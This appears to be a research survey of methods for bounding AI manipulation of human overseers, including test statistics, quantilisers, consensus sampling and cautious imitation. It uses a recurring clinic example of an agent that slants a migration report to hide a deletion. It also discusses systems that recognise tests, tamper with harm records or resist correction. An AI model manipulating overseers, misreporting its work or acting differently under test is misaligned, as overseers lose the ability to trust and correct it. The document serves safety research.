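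The researchers' examples are deliberately simple and assume that developers know exactly how a person's preferences will change. They argue that this assumption makes the result stronger, since the goals fail even with perfect information. They are cautiously optimistic, because people help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count.

### What a person would value if the system did nothing

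The alignment researcher Max Harms doesn't know how to formally distinguish counsel from manipulation. As a stopgap, he would penalise both by comparing a person's values with what they would have been if the system had done nothing. He accepts that this is bad in one respect, because it would discourage a system even from discussing the history of philosophy.

Steven Byrnes argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that Harms understates the problem, because even true information can change what a person wants. Harms replied that the penalty would protect only basic values, so a system could still give people facts that changed only their plans. Harms agreed that a system might warp his values with a series of facts, and he wants the penalty to prevent that. Byrnes then added a note to his post saying his objection might be overstated.

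Harms's reply exempts useful reports from the penalty, but it also exempts the slanted migration report. That report changes the engineer's plan by hiding a relevant fact, but it doesn't change how much she cares about patients' records. Developers who used this penalty would need some other protection against deception and one-sided selection of facts.

Harms allows one exception. The system may tell him a moving story about pigs if that is needed to cancel another pressure and bring him back towards what he would have valued if the system had done nothing. A system that tries to match a baseline can therefore have a reason to influence people, unlike one that merely ignores a path. If the developers estimated the baseline wrongly, the system would have a reason to push people towards the wrong estimate.

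What counts as "doing nothing" is also unclear for a system that people use every day. Carroll and colleagues use the same comparison to define influence, and they admit that it is hard to apply. Suppose someone has talked to a chatbot for a year. If developers ask what she would value had it stayed silent today, the baseline includes the past year's changes to her values, so the chatbot can shift them a long way in small steps. If they ask what she would value had she never used it, they have to imagine how the past year of her life would have gone without it.

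### What a person would conclude after reflection

Byrnes considers a baseline that treats true information better, namely what the person would eventually conclude with unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. Influence towards that conclusion would count as counsel, and influence away from it as manipulation. At the clinic, the engineer would, with enough time, read the whole plan and find the deletion at step fourteen, so this baseline correctly classes the plain report as counsel and the slanted one as manipulation.

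Byrnes thinks the idea is worth considering, but he has several doubts. A person might go mad if she thought for an unlimited time, and for some people even ideal reflection might not lead to true beliefs. A system that acted on the conclusions she would hypothetically reach might also refuse correction now. If she told it to stop and it predicted that she would eventually change her mind, it would have a reason to carry on.

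Abram Demski suggested a more practical version in reply. People trust certain slow ways of revising their beliefs, and developers could train a fast AI system to predict where those would lead. The clinic might have three engineers spend a week on each of a few hundred old plans, then train a model to predict their verdicts on new ones. The developers wouldn't need to know the right answers, only how people's opinions changed as they thought. But the engineers would have to work free of the system's influence, and nobody could check the predictions about questions that people had never examined slowly.

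Another commenter described, without much confidence, a proposal by researchers at the Alignment Research Center that neatly addresses the problem that a brainwashed person is glad to have been brainwashed. The system considers every action it could take and the different future selves the person could become as a result. It takes an action only if those selves would approve on the whole, including the many who never experienced it. For example, the system might be able to show a person an irresistible advert that would make them want a world full of paperclips. The self who saw the advert would be delighted, but nearly all the others would be horrified if an honest system told them about it, so the system doesn't show the advert.

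The verdict depends on how much weight each future self gets. Suppose one experience would make a person care a point more about cats than about dogs, and no experience would shift her towards dogs. If the selves who have the experience and those who never do get equal weight, their combined view moves half a point towards cats. But someone has to choose the weights, and there may be no neutral way to choose them. The commenter expects the method to fail for extremely capable systems if people rely only on future humans, though it might work long enough to hand the judgement to a trustworthy AI system.

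### Keeping a person able to say no

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, don't try to protect everything a person thinks. They want to protect her ability to stop the system, and they set three conditions:

- **Obedience.** The system shuts down whenever she tells it to.
- **Vigilance.** She tells it to shut down whenever, given what she has seen, stopping has a higher expected value than continuing.
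- **Caution.** Shutting down has an expected value of at least 0, where 0 is a neutral outcome. This prevents the system from making itself indispensable.

A system that meets all three conditions has an expected value of at least 0 to her. Stopping it is worth at least 0, and whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, she tells it to stop and it obeys.

The slanted migration report violates the vigilance condition because it leads the engineer to approve plans that are on average worse than doing nothing. Any other method that made her approve a plan she ought to refuse would also violate the condition, including the unknown tenth method.

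However, the conditions allow the agent to choose its own test, as the prosecutor did. A plan that passes such a test is just good enough that stopping would be no better, so the engineer is vigilant when she approves it. The agent then meets all three conditions, although the clinic gains nothing from the test. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that the conditions also allow other manipulation. A system might cure cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant person would let it continue because the good outweighed the harm.

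#### An operator whose reports a system can distort

Carey and Everitt also show that removing the incentive to influence a person's instructions may leave her worse off. They examine causal indifference, a form of path-specific objective that ignores the system's effect on whether she asks it to shut down. In their example, she prefers shutdown half the time, and the system gains a little extra by manipulating her, for reasons unrelated to her request. Because its objective ignores the effect on her request, the system manipulates her. She then sometimes fails to ask for shutdown when she wants it, and loses 4 each time. On average she gets −1/4, when shutting the system down would have given her 0. The clinic's report C has the same problem, but here the harm is to the judgement that was supposed to catch it.

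A system that tries to work out what a person wants and provide it can fail in a different way. In another example, an operator wants one of three options, each equally likely. If the system leaves her alone, she reports her wish correctly, and the system scores 2/3 on average by doing as she says. If it manipulates her, she asks for the next option along instead. With information about this shift, the system can work out from her request which option she wanted, give it to her, and score more than 2/3.

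That system serves her wishes, but she no longer controls it through what she says. If manipulation distorts her reports differently than the system assumes, the system mistranslates them and gives her the wrong option every time, and its average score falls to −2/3. The honest system would have averaged 2/3 with either kind of operator. A developer who measured only the first operator's satisfaction would prefer the manipulative system.

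Carey and Everitt propose ruling out these failures by letting a system pursue its goal only in ways that meet all three conditions. They acknowledge that vigilance and caution depend on what is actually good for the person, and that developers who could calculate that would hardly need her instructions. They suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of her or training the system to spell out its consequences. But the guarantee holds only if her vigilance is certain, and they expect some existing methods to fall short of that.

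### Whether a useful explainer can be indifferent

Byrnes also considers making a system indifferent to what people end up wanting. It would supply relevant information and have no preference about the result. He thinks this fits ordinary ideas about manipulation well, but he rejects it because he most wants advanced AI to discover important and unfamiliar truths and explain them. A good explainer notices where the listener is confused and looks for a better way to put things. A system with no preference about what the listener ends up believing would have no reason to do this, and he expects it to be incomprehensible or useless.

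One reader proposed that a system could care whether people fully understand the evidence and arguments, but not what they conclude. If they understood an argument and still dismissed it, the system would not press them further. The clinic could try something like this by scoring the agent on whether the engineer can say what would happen if the new database failed on its second day. The score would be the same whether she then approved or refused, so the agent would have a reason to explain but none to win her approval.

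This answers much of Byrnes's objection for ordinary oversight, where someone other than the agent can set the questions, but less of it for discoveries that only the system understands. Byrnes also thinks that beliefs and desires are too entangled for a system to aim at one without affecting the other. And fully understanding the evidence protects people only if they get the right evidence. The person who switched to the worse of two options fully understood the data she had seen, but all of it was about the better option.

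Another reader would let a system influence beliefs only in permitted ways, mainly by answering the question someone has asked without considering what they will do with the answer. A system helping to draft rules for AI systems could leave a note explaining why it feared a rule would have bad results, but it couldn't frame the whole discussion to get a different rule. The reader concedes that the system's explanations might be somewhat worse as a result.

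This approach removes the agent's incentive to influence people and also limits it to a list of approved means, and each measure makes up for a weakness in the other. An agent limited to evidence and argument can still choose only the facts that favour its plan, but it has no reason to do so if it gains nothing from approval. An agent with no stake in the engineer's opinion might still frighten her as a side effect, as report C did, and limiting it to evidence and argument could forbid some of the ways it might do so.

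## What could guarantee that every method is covered

A developer can rule out many methods of manipulation by removing the clinic agent's incentive to win approval and limiting it to evidence and argument. To claim that no methods remain, the developer needs an argument that also covers methods nobody has described. Testers could measure how often the system manipulates people, whatever the method. Developers could keep the system close to behaviour they already trust, or make it ask a person whenever its training leaves open whether something is manipulation.

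### What a clean test record shows

Suppose testers hold n independent conversations with a system and find no manipulation. If the system manipulates people at a rate p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a system manipulates people in a fraction p of conversations, the chance that n independent conversations contain no manipulation is (1 − p)^n. This equals 0.05 when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time, so 3/n is a 95 per cent upper limit on the rate. After 300 conversations with no manipulation, the limit is 1 per cent. The rate includes manipulation by methods the testers hadn't listed, provided they notice it.

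Random tests can miss a serious problem that affects few users. If a system manipulates only the 2 per cent of users who are vulnerable, as one of the models trained on simulated users did, 100 random tests have a 13 per cent chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of missing it. With 150 tests, the chance falls to 5 per cent. If the system manipulates only three-quarters of the vulnerable users, 100 tests have a 22 per cent chance of missing it.

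The number of people affected depends on how widely people use the system. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates expected failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. After 3,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be 0.1 per cent, which would mean 1,000 failures a day for a service that handles a million conversations daily. Models with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold or more in expected failures.

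When failures are very rare, passing every test is little evidence that a system never fails. Suppose testers think it equally likely that a system never manipulates anyone and that it does so in 1 conversation in 10,000. The manipulative system would pass 1,000 tests about 90 per cent of the time, so a clean result should lower the probability they give it only from 50 to 47.5 per cent. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) considers unsafe outputs as rare as one in a million, and adds that a model's outputs aren't always independent, as the 3/n rule requires them to be.

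*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that for any limit on the number of tests, there is a harm rate below which finding no failures can't be informative, however varied the prompts. Testers can sometimes get around this problem by scoring more strictly, because a judge that also flags borderline replies will find more failures, perhaps enough to measure.

Testers can also look where failures are likely. If they know which users are vulnerable, a few conversations with those users will expose a system that always manipulates them. But one trained model chose which users to manipulate by whether they liked red, and testers would have had no reason to try that. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) offers a way to estimate how often fine-tuned models produce rare failures. On variants of a small model, Qwen3-8B, its estimates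 were within a factor of three of the measured rate for 30 of 35 main targets. All 35 were failures the researchers could already define and had seen at least five times in ordinary samples, so the result doesn't show that the method would work for a kind of manipulation nobody has noticed.

### What the tests take for granted

The 3/n rule assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones, and evidence on manipulation casts doubt on this. Standard sycophancy tests missed much of the harm in the models trained on simulated users, OpenAI's release checks missed GPT-4o's flattery, and models' rankings in one manipulation task barely predicted their rankings in another. Drawing test conversations from real use would help, but testers would need many of them. In Anthropic's study of Claude, about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to leave the user with false beliefs. Testers would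 have to examine about 3,900 conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of these.

Reviewers would also have to recognise the manipulation. If they spot only half of it, the upper limit doubles to 6/n, and review can't set any limit for a method they never spot. Automated judges often disagree with people on the harder cases, so they probably miss a substantial share.

Measuring people's decisions avoids this problem. Testers could give some engineers the agent's reports and others a neutral account of the same plans, then compare how many bad plans each group approves. If those who read the agent's reports approved more, testers would know something was wrong even if they couldn't name the method. But this takes many more people. Suppose engineers normally approve 10 per cent of bad plans, and the agent gets the vulnerable 2 per cent of engineers to approve all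 of them. The overall rate would rise only to 11.8 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that rise, by the usual statistical standard, testers would need about 4,700 engineers in each group, judging one plan each. They would need only 150 conversations if they could recognise each manipulation directly.

The rule also fails if the system behaves differently when people test it. Suppose it recognises 90 per cent of tests and behaves well in those. Then 100 tests are about as informative as 10, and the chance of missing the system that manipulates 2 per cent of users rises from 13 to 82 per cent. More tests would eventually solve this, but not if the system decided once, for the whole evaluation, whether it was being tested. If it decided correctly 90 per cent of the time, it would pass at least 90 per cent of evaluations of any length. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot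 Prove* makes a similar argument that when a system adopts a single strategy on inferring that it is being tested, that strategy limits how much information all the tests together can reveal.

It is hard to find out whether a particular system does this. The AI Security Institute couldn't tell how far an agent that deceived a software maintainer had believed the exercise was fictional. If an agent behaved well in a test, the same doubt would remain, and there would be no misbehaviour to investigate.

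Finally, the harm has to appear before the test ends. OpenAI took three months to discover what one model's report had left out, and a slow change in someone's values could take years to affect a decision. Longer tests catch more delayed harm, but testers can run fewer of them, which raises the 3/n limit.

### Limiting how hard a system searches

Developers can avoid some of these problems by limiting how far a system departs from a source they trust. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to do this in her 2016 paper *Quantilizers*. She was concerned about systems that maximise a goal that omits something people care about. MIRI's 2015 announcement of the work, *New paper*, gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

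A quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution, such as the reports that careful engineers would write. It ranks these reports by score, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one at random. If one of 10,000 such reports is manipulative and q = 0.01, the system keeps the 100 reports most likely to win approval. The manipulative report may well be among them, but the system picks it at most 1 time in 100.

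In general, let D(a) be the probability that the trusted source takes action a, and let Q(a) be the probability that the quantiliser does. Discarding everything outside the best fraction q can make an action at most 1/q times as likely, so

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Let c(a) ≥ 0 be the harm that action a causes. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted source.

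This bound holds no matter which actions are harmful or why, so it covers the tenth method without anyone having to list it. It also holds no matter how cleverly the system ranks the reports. Taylor proved that if developers know only the harm's expected value under the trusted source, no other way of choosing gives a better guarantee.

| Fraction kept (q) | Reports kept out of 10,000 | Highest possible chance of the manipulative report |
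|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 10 | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 100% |

Developers who train a model on human feedback usually penalise it for moving away from its starting point, but this penalty gives no such ceiling. In the earlier example, where overseers prefer slanted reports 60 per cent of the time, twenty units of optimisation pressure would raise the probability of a slanted report from 1 in 10,000 to about 25 per cent, and further pressure would raise it towards certainty.

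#### What the limit costs

The ceiling applies to good actions too. If engineers would think of a brilliant migration plan only once in a million attempts, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 proposes it at most once in 10,000. To get plans that people would hardly ever think of, developers have to make q tiny, which makes the bound on harm too weak to be useful.

*When to use quantilization* concludes that quantilization is best when some fairly common actions are much better than the average one. Otherwise, imitating the trusted source is better. Reports to an overseer seem a good case for quantilization, since many engineers write clear reports and the system only has to choose among those reports.

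#### Repeated use

Even a small chance of manipulation in each report adds up over many reports. If an agent sends 100 reports, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being manipulative, the probability that at least one is manipulative is 63 per cent. If engineers sent 100 reports, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being manipulative, that probability would be 1 per cent.

The increase is much larger if the harm depends on a combination of actions. Suppose three particular reports are harmless alone but would mislead the engineer if they arrived in a row. If careful writers would send each of them 1 time in 100, they would send all three once in a million. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 that chose each report separately could send all three every time. If it instead ranked whole sequences of three reports and picked from the best hundredth, the risk would be at most 1 in 10,000. But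 the developers would then have to choose the sequence in advance, or at least a plan for how each report would depend on what came before.

#### Whether anyone can trust the source

The guarantee is only as good as the trusted source. If 1 in 20 of the source's reports is slanted, a quantiliser with q = 0.05 could send only slanted reports. A language model that imitates human writing, including its guilt trips, can manipulate people even if nobody has trained it to win approval.

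The developers therefore have to estimate how often the source's reports are manipulative. To show with 95 per cent confidence that no more than 1 report in 10,000 is, they would need to review 30,000 reports and find no manipulation. Their reviewers would have to recognise manipulation when it occurred, which is the problem the quantiliser seemed to avoid. Still, testing engineers' past reports is easier than testing an AI system, because the engineers weren't adapting to the test.

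In a discussion on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, one contributor called training a quantiliser an open problem. Developers can approximate one without further training by drawing 100 reports from a trusted model and using the one with the highest score. If each report has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being manipulative, the chance that any of the 100 is manipulative is at most 1 per cent. This approach requires a model that accurately reproduces careful reports, including how rarely they are manipulative.

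#### Several sources, some of them faulty

Developers may have several models and good reason to trust most of them, without knowing which. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, describe a way to use such a group. In each round, their algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and checks how likely every model was to produce it. The algorithm accepts the output with a probability equal to

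(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all the probabilities),

where s is the number of models that the developers believe are safe. If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it gives no answer.

For example, suppose three models could write the clinic's report, with s = 2. A faulty model produces a particular slanted report with probability 0.3, and each of the other two models produces it with probability 0.0001. Picking a model at random would produce the slanted report about 10 per cent of the time. When the algorithm draws this report, the ratio is 0.0001 to about 0.1, so it accepts the report about one time in 1,000. The algorithm would always accept a plain report that all three models were equally likely to write.

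Kalai and colleagues prove that the probability of an unsafe output is at most R times the average probability for the s safest models. The result applies to any set of unsafe outputs, so nobody has to define manipulation, and it holds however capable a faulty model is. They developed the method for dangers that nobody can detect by inspecting an output, such as secret messages hidden in images.

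The method works only if the safe models often give similar probabilities to the same outputs. Language models can word a report in many ways, so even safe models may overlap very little, and the algorithm will then usually decline to answer. The bound also applies to one prompt at a time and doesn't cover harm that builds up over many interactions. A problem specific to manipulation is that models trained on similar ratings may all have learned to please people in the same way, and comparing them would not reveal this.

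### Acting only where interpretations agree

The approaches so far don't use what a system has learned about manipulation. Abram Demski hopes for a guarantee that would, by making a system cautious wherever its training supports more than one interpretation. Suppose the training data for the clinic's agent contains examples of the nine known methods and some plain reports. At least three rules would fit that data.

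| Proposed report | Rule: avoid the nine methods | Rule: avoid approval she would withdraw if she understood the method | Rule: avoid the nine methods and any mention of patients | What a cautious agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Sends it |
| One of the nine methods | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Does not send it |
| The tenth method | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Asks |
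| A true story about a patient | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Asks |

*Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) proves a guarantee for this approach. The system answers a question only if every candidate rule that fits its training data gives the same answer, and otherwise outputs "don't know". If the true rule is among the candidates, it fits the data, so a unanimous answer must be correct. This holds even if the new questions look nothing like the training examples.

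The drawback is that the system often declines to answer. When Khani and colleagues tested their method on questions about American geography, all its answers were right, but it fully translated only 59 per cent of the questions into a form a computer could use. The guarantee can also hold when a known number of training labels are wrong, if the system keeps every rule that fits all but that many labels. More rules then remain, so they agree less often.

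For manipulation, the difficulty is choosing the candidate rules. If the developers leave out the true rule, the remaining rules can agree and all be wrong. If they include every possible way of classifying reports, then for any report the agent hasn't seen, some of the rules will disagree, so the agent will ask about every new report.

Agreement between today's language models cannot replace a complete set of candidates. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families answered test questions. When all four agreed, they were right 99.5 per cent of the time on competition mathematics problems. On GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two sets of broader and harder questions, their unanimous answers were right only 76.9 and 70.2 per cent of the time, because the models shared errors. Questions about manipulation are probably more like these harder sets than like the mathematics problems.

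#### Imitating a person and asking when unsure

An agent has to act repeatedly, and its mistakes can change what happens later. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proves a result for this case, using a system that imitates a demonstrator, such as a careful engineer who writes reports. The system keeps a set of plausible models of her and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it hands the decision to her.

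| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain report | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Slanted report | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Short summary | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ask the engineer | – | – | – | 0.2 |

In one plausible model, the engineer never writes slanted reports, so the imitator never writes them either. As it sees more of her decisions, the models converge and it asks less often. Cohen and colleagues also prove that if an event would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in control throughout, it remains unlikely with the imitator in control. The event can be anything, including manipulation by an unknown method or by a combination of several reports, so this result covers the sequences on which the quantiliser failed.

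It relies on several assumptions:

- The true model of the demonstrator is among the candidates.
- The developers set the threshold for a plausible model, α, well below the prior probability w that the system gives the true one. The true model then always stays in the plausible set with probability at least 1 − α/w.
- The world responds to an action in the same way whether the demonstrator or the imitator takes it. An engineer who trusts a colleague's report more than an identical one from an AI system would violate this.

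With w = 1/1,000 and α = 1/100,000, there is at least a 99 per cent chance that the true model always stays in the plausible set. But with those figures and three possible actions, the theorem's upper limit on the probability of an event that the demonstrator would cause once in a million is far above 1, so it rules nothing out. Cohen and colleagues call their bounds' dependence on w a weakness.

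The system did much better in a small simulation than the theorem guarantees. It started with about half a million candidate models of a travel agent and imitated her as she chose restaurants for three fussy clients. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, roughly 4 per cent of the clients' requests, and no client left. The candidates included the true model by design, and nobody in the simulation could manipulate anyone.

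#### How many questions it takes

A system that rarely asks for help needs some other way to know what is safe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider an agent with a mentor who can always avoid disaster. Even assuming that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones, they prove that in the worst case, an agent that asks about a shrinking share of its decisions is almost certain to cause a disaster eventually. The agent may learn nothing about one kind of situation from the mentor's answer about another, so it has to guess, and small risks accumulate. If each wrong guess carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster through 5,000 wrong guesses is below 1 per cent.

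This result no longer holds if the mentor's behaviour is also assumed to follow a pattern simple enough to learn. The agent then asks the mentor for help whenever a situation looks unfamiliar, and both how often it asks and its added risk of disaster shrink towards zero. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), shows that such an agent can also perform well at its task, even when some actions are irreversible.

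The assumption about similar situations is doubtful for manipulation. Moving the mention of the backups' deletion from the first page to step fourteen barely changes the report's text, but it changes whether the engineer notices the deletion. The agent would need a measure of similarity that separates those two reports, and finding one is close to defining manipulation.

Learning can also be slow. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the limit on the number of questions over T decisions grows as

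T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)),

where n is the number of features that describe a situation. For a million decisions, this is 100,000 questions if one feature is enough, and about 720,000 if there are ten. An agent that asked so often would probably cause the same approval fatigue as Claude Code's permission prompts.

#### When the system can influence the answers

Asking a person is safe only if her answer is sound. In these models, the system hands over a decision, but in practice it has to ask a question, and it usually chooses the wording. The clinic's agent could ask whether it may shorten the routine clean-up section of its report. If the engineer agreed, the agent would record that moving the deletion was acceptable, and every later interpretation of its training would have to fit that answer.

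Plaut and colleagues exclude this danger by assuming that the mentor's policy never changes. Cohen and colleagues allow the demonstrator's behaviour to depend on everything that has happened to her, including manipulation. Their result still offers some protection in principle, because it compares events with what would have happened if she had been in control throughout. If she would hardly ever have come to approve hidden deletions on her own, the imitator should be unlikely to lead her to approve them. However, the bound is too loose to rely on in practice.

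In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose blocking an action if any sufficiently plausible theory of the world gives it too high a chance of causing harm. Suppose five equally plausible theories put that chance at 1, 1, 2, 3 and 40 per cent. A system that blocks actions above 10 per cent would allow this one if it used the average, 9.4 per cent, but block it if it used the most cautious estimate, 40 per cent. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the true chance of harm never exceeds the most cautious estimate, provided the true theory has some prior weight and the threshold for plausibility is low enough.

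They then consider a system that can tamper with the records of harm. One theory predicts harm itself, and another predicts only whether anyone records it. As long as the records are accurate, the two fit the evidence equally well. For manipulation, one theory predicts whether the engineer's judgement is unsound, and the other predicts only whether she objects. After a successful manipulation she doesn't object, so the evidence begins to favour the second theory, which is wrong. But before the first manipulation both theories are still plausible, and a system that acts on the more cautious one will avoid that manipulation.

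This is the most promising answer to manipulated feedback among these results, because it doesn't require anyone to notice the manipulation afterwards. But the system must start with a theory that correctly describes unsound judgement, and it must start before anyone has corrupted its evidence. A system already trained on approvals won with slanted reports would not meet the second condition.

Caution can also make a system useless. Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simulated game in which some choices caused an explosion. With a very low threshold for plausibility, it rejected almost every action. With a high threshold, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. They also do not resolve how to stop an agent from learning to find loopholes in the estimate of risk. For a large AI system, another trained model would produce that estimate, and the agent might be able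 to mislead that model much as it could mislead an overseer.

### How capable a system each argument can handle

| Argument | What it can establish | What has to be sound | Systems it can handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean tests | An upper limit on how often the system manipulates people in similar conditions | The testers' ability to recognise manipulation or its effects | Those that don't behave differently when people test them |
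| Quantilising | Manipulation is at most 1/q times as common as in the trusted source | The trusted source | Those that only need to choose among things the source might well do |
| Consensus sampling | Manipulation is at most R times as common as in the safest models | Enough of the models, which must also overlap | Any, if the faulty models are few enough |
| Caution under disagreement | Correct behaviour where all plausible interpretations agree | The set of interpretations and the people who answer | Any in theory, but the known bounds are too loose for complex settings |

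Testing is the only one of these that developers can readily apply to today's chatbots and agents, and it becomes less reliable as systems get better at recognising tests. Quantilising gives firmer protection against a system that is good at finding manipulative reports, but it does so by preventing the system from doing much that people wouldn't do. It therefore suits a system's reports to its overseer better than the work they describe. The agent could search freely for a good migration plan and still choose its report from those a careful engineer might write.

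For such reports, developers could combine tests with a quantiliser, an agent that would choose at random from the best tenth of the reports careful engineers might write. If reviewers found no manipulation in 3,000 of the engineers' reports, they could be 95 per cent confident that the engineers' rate was at most 0.1 per cent. The quantiliser would then manipulate the overseer at most 1 per cent of the time by any method the reviewers could recognise. If the engineers often used a method the reviewers didn't recognise, the quantiliser could use it up to ten times as often as the engineers did.
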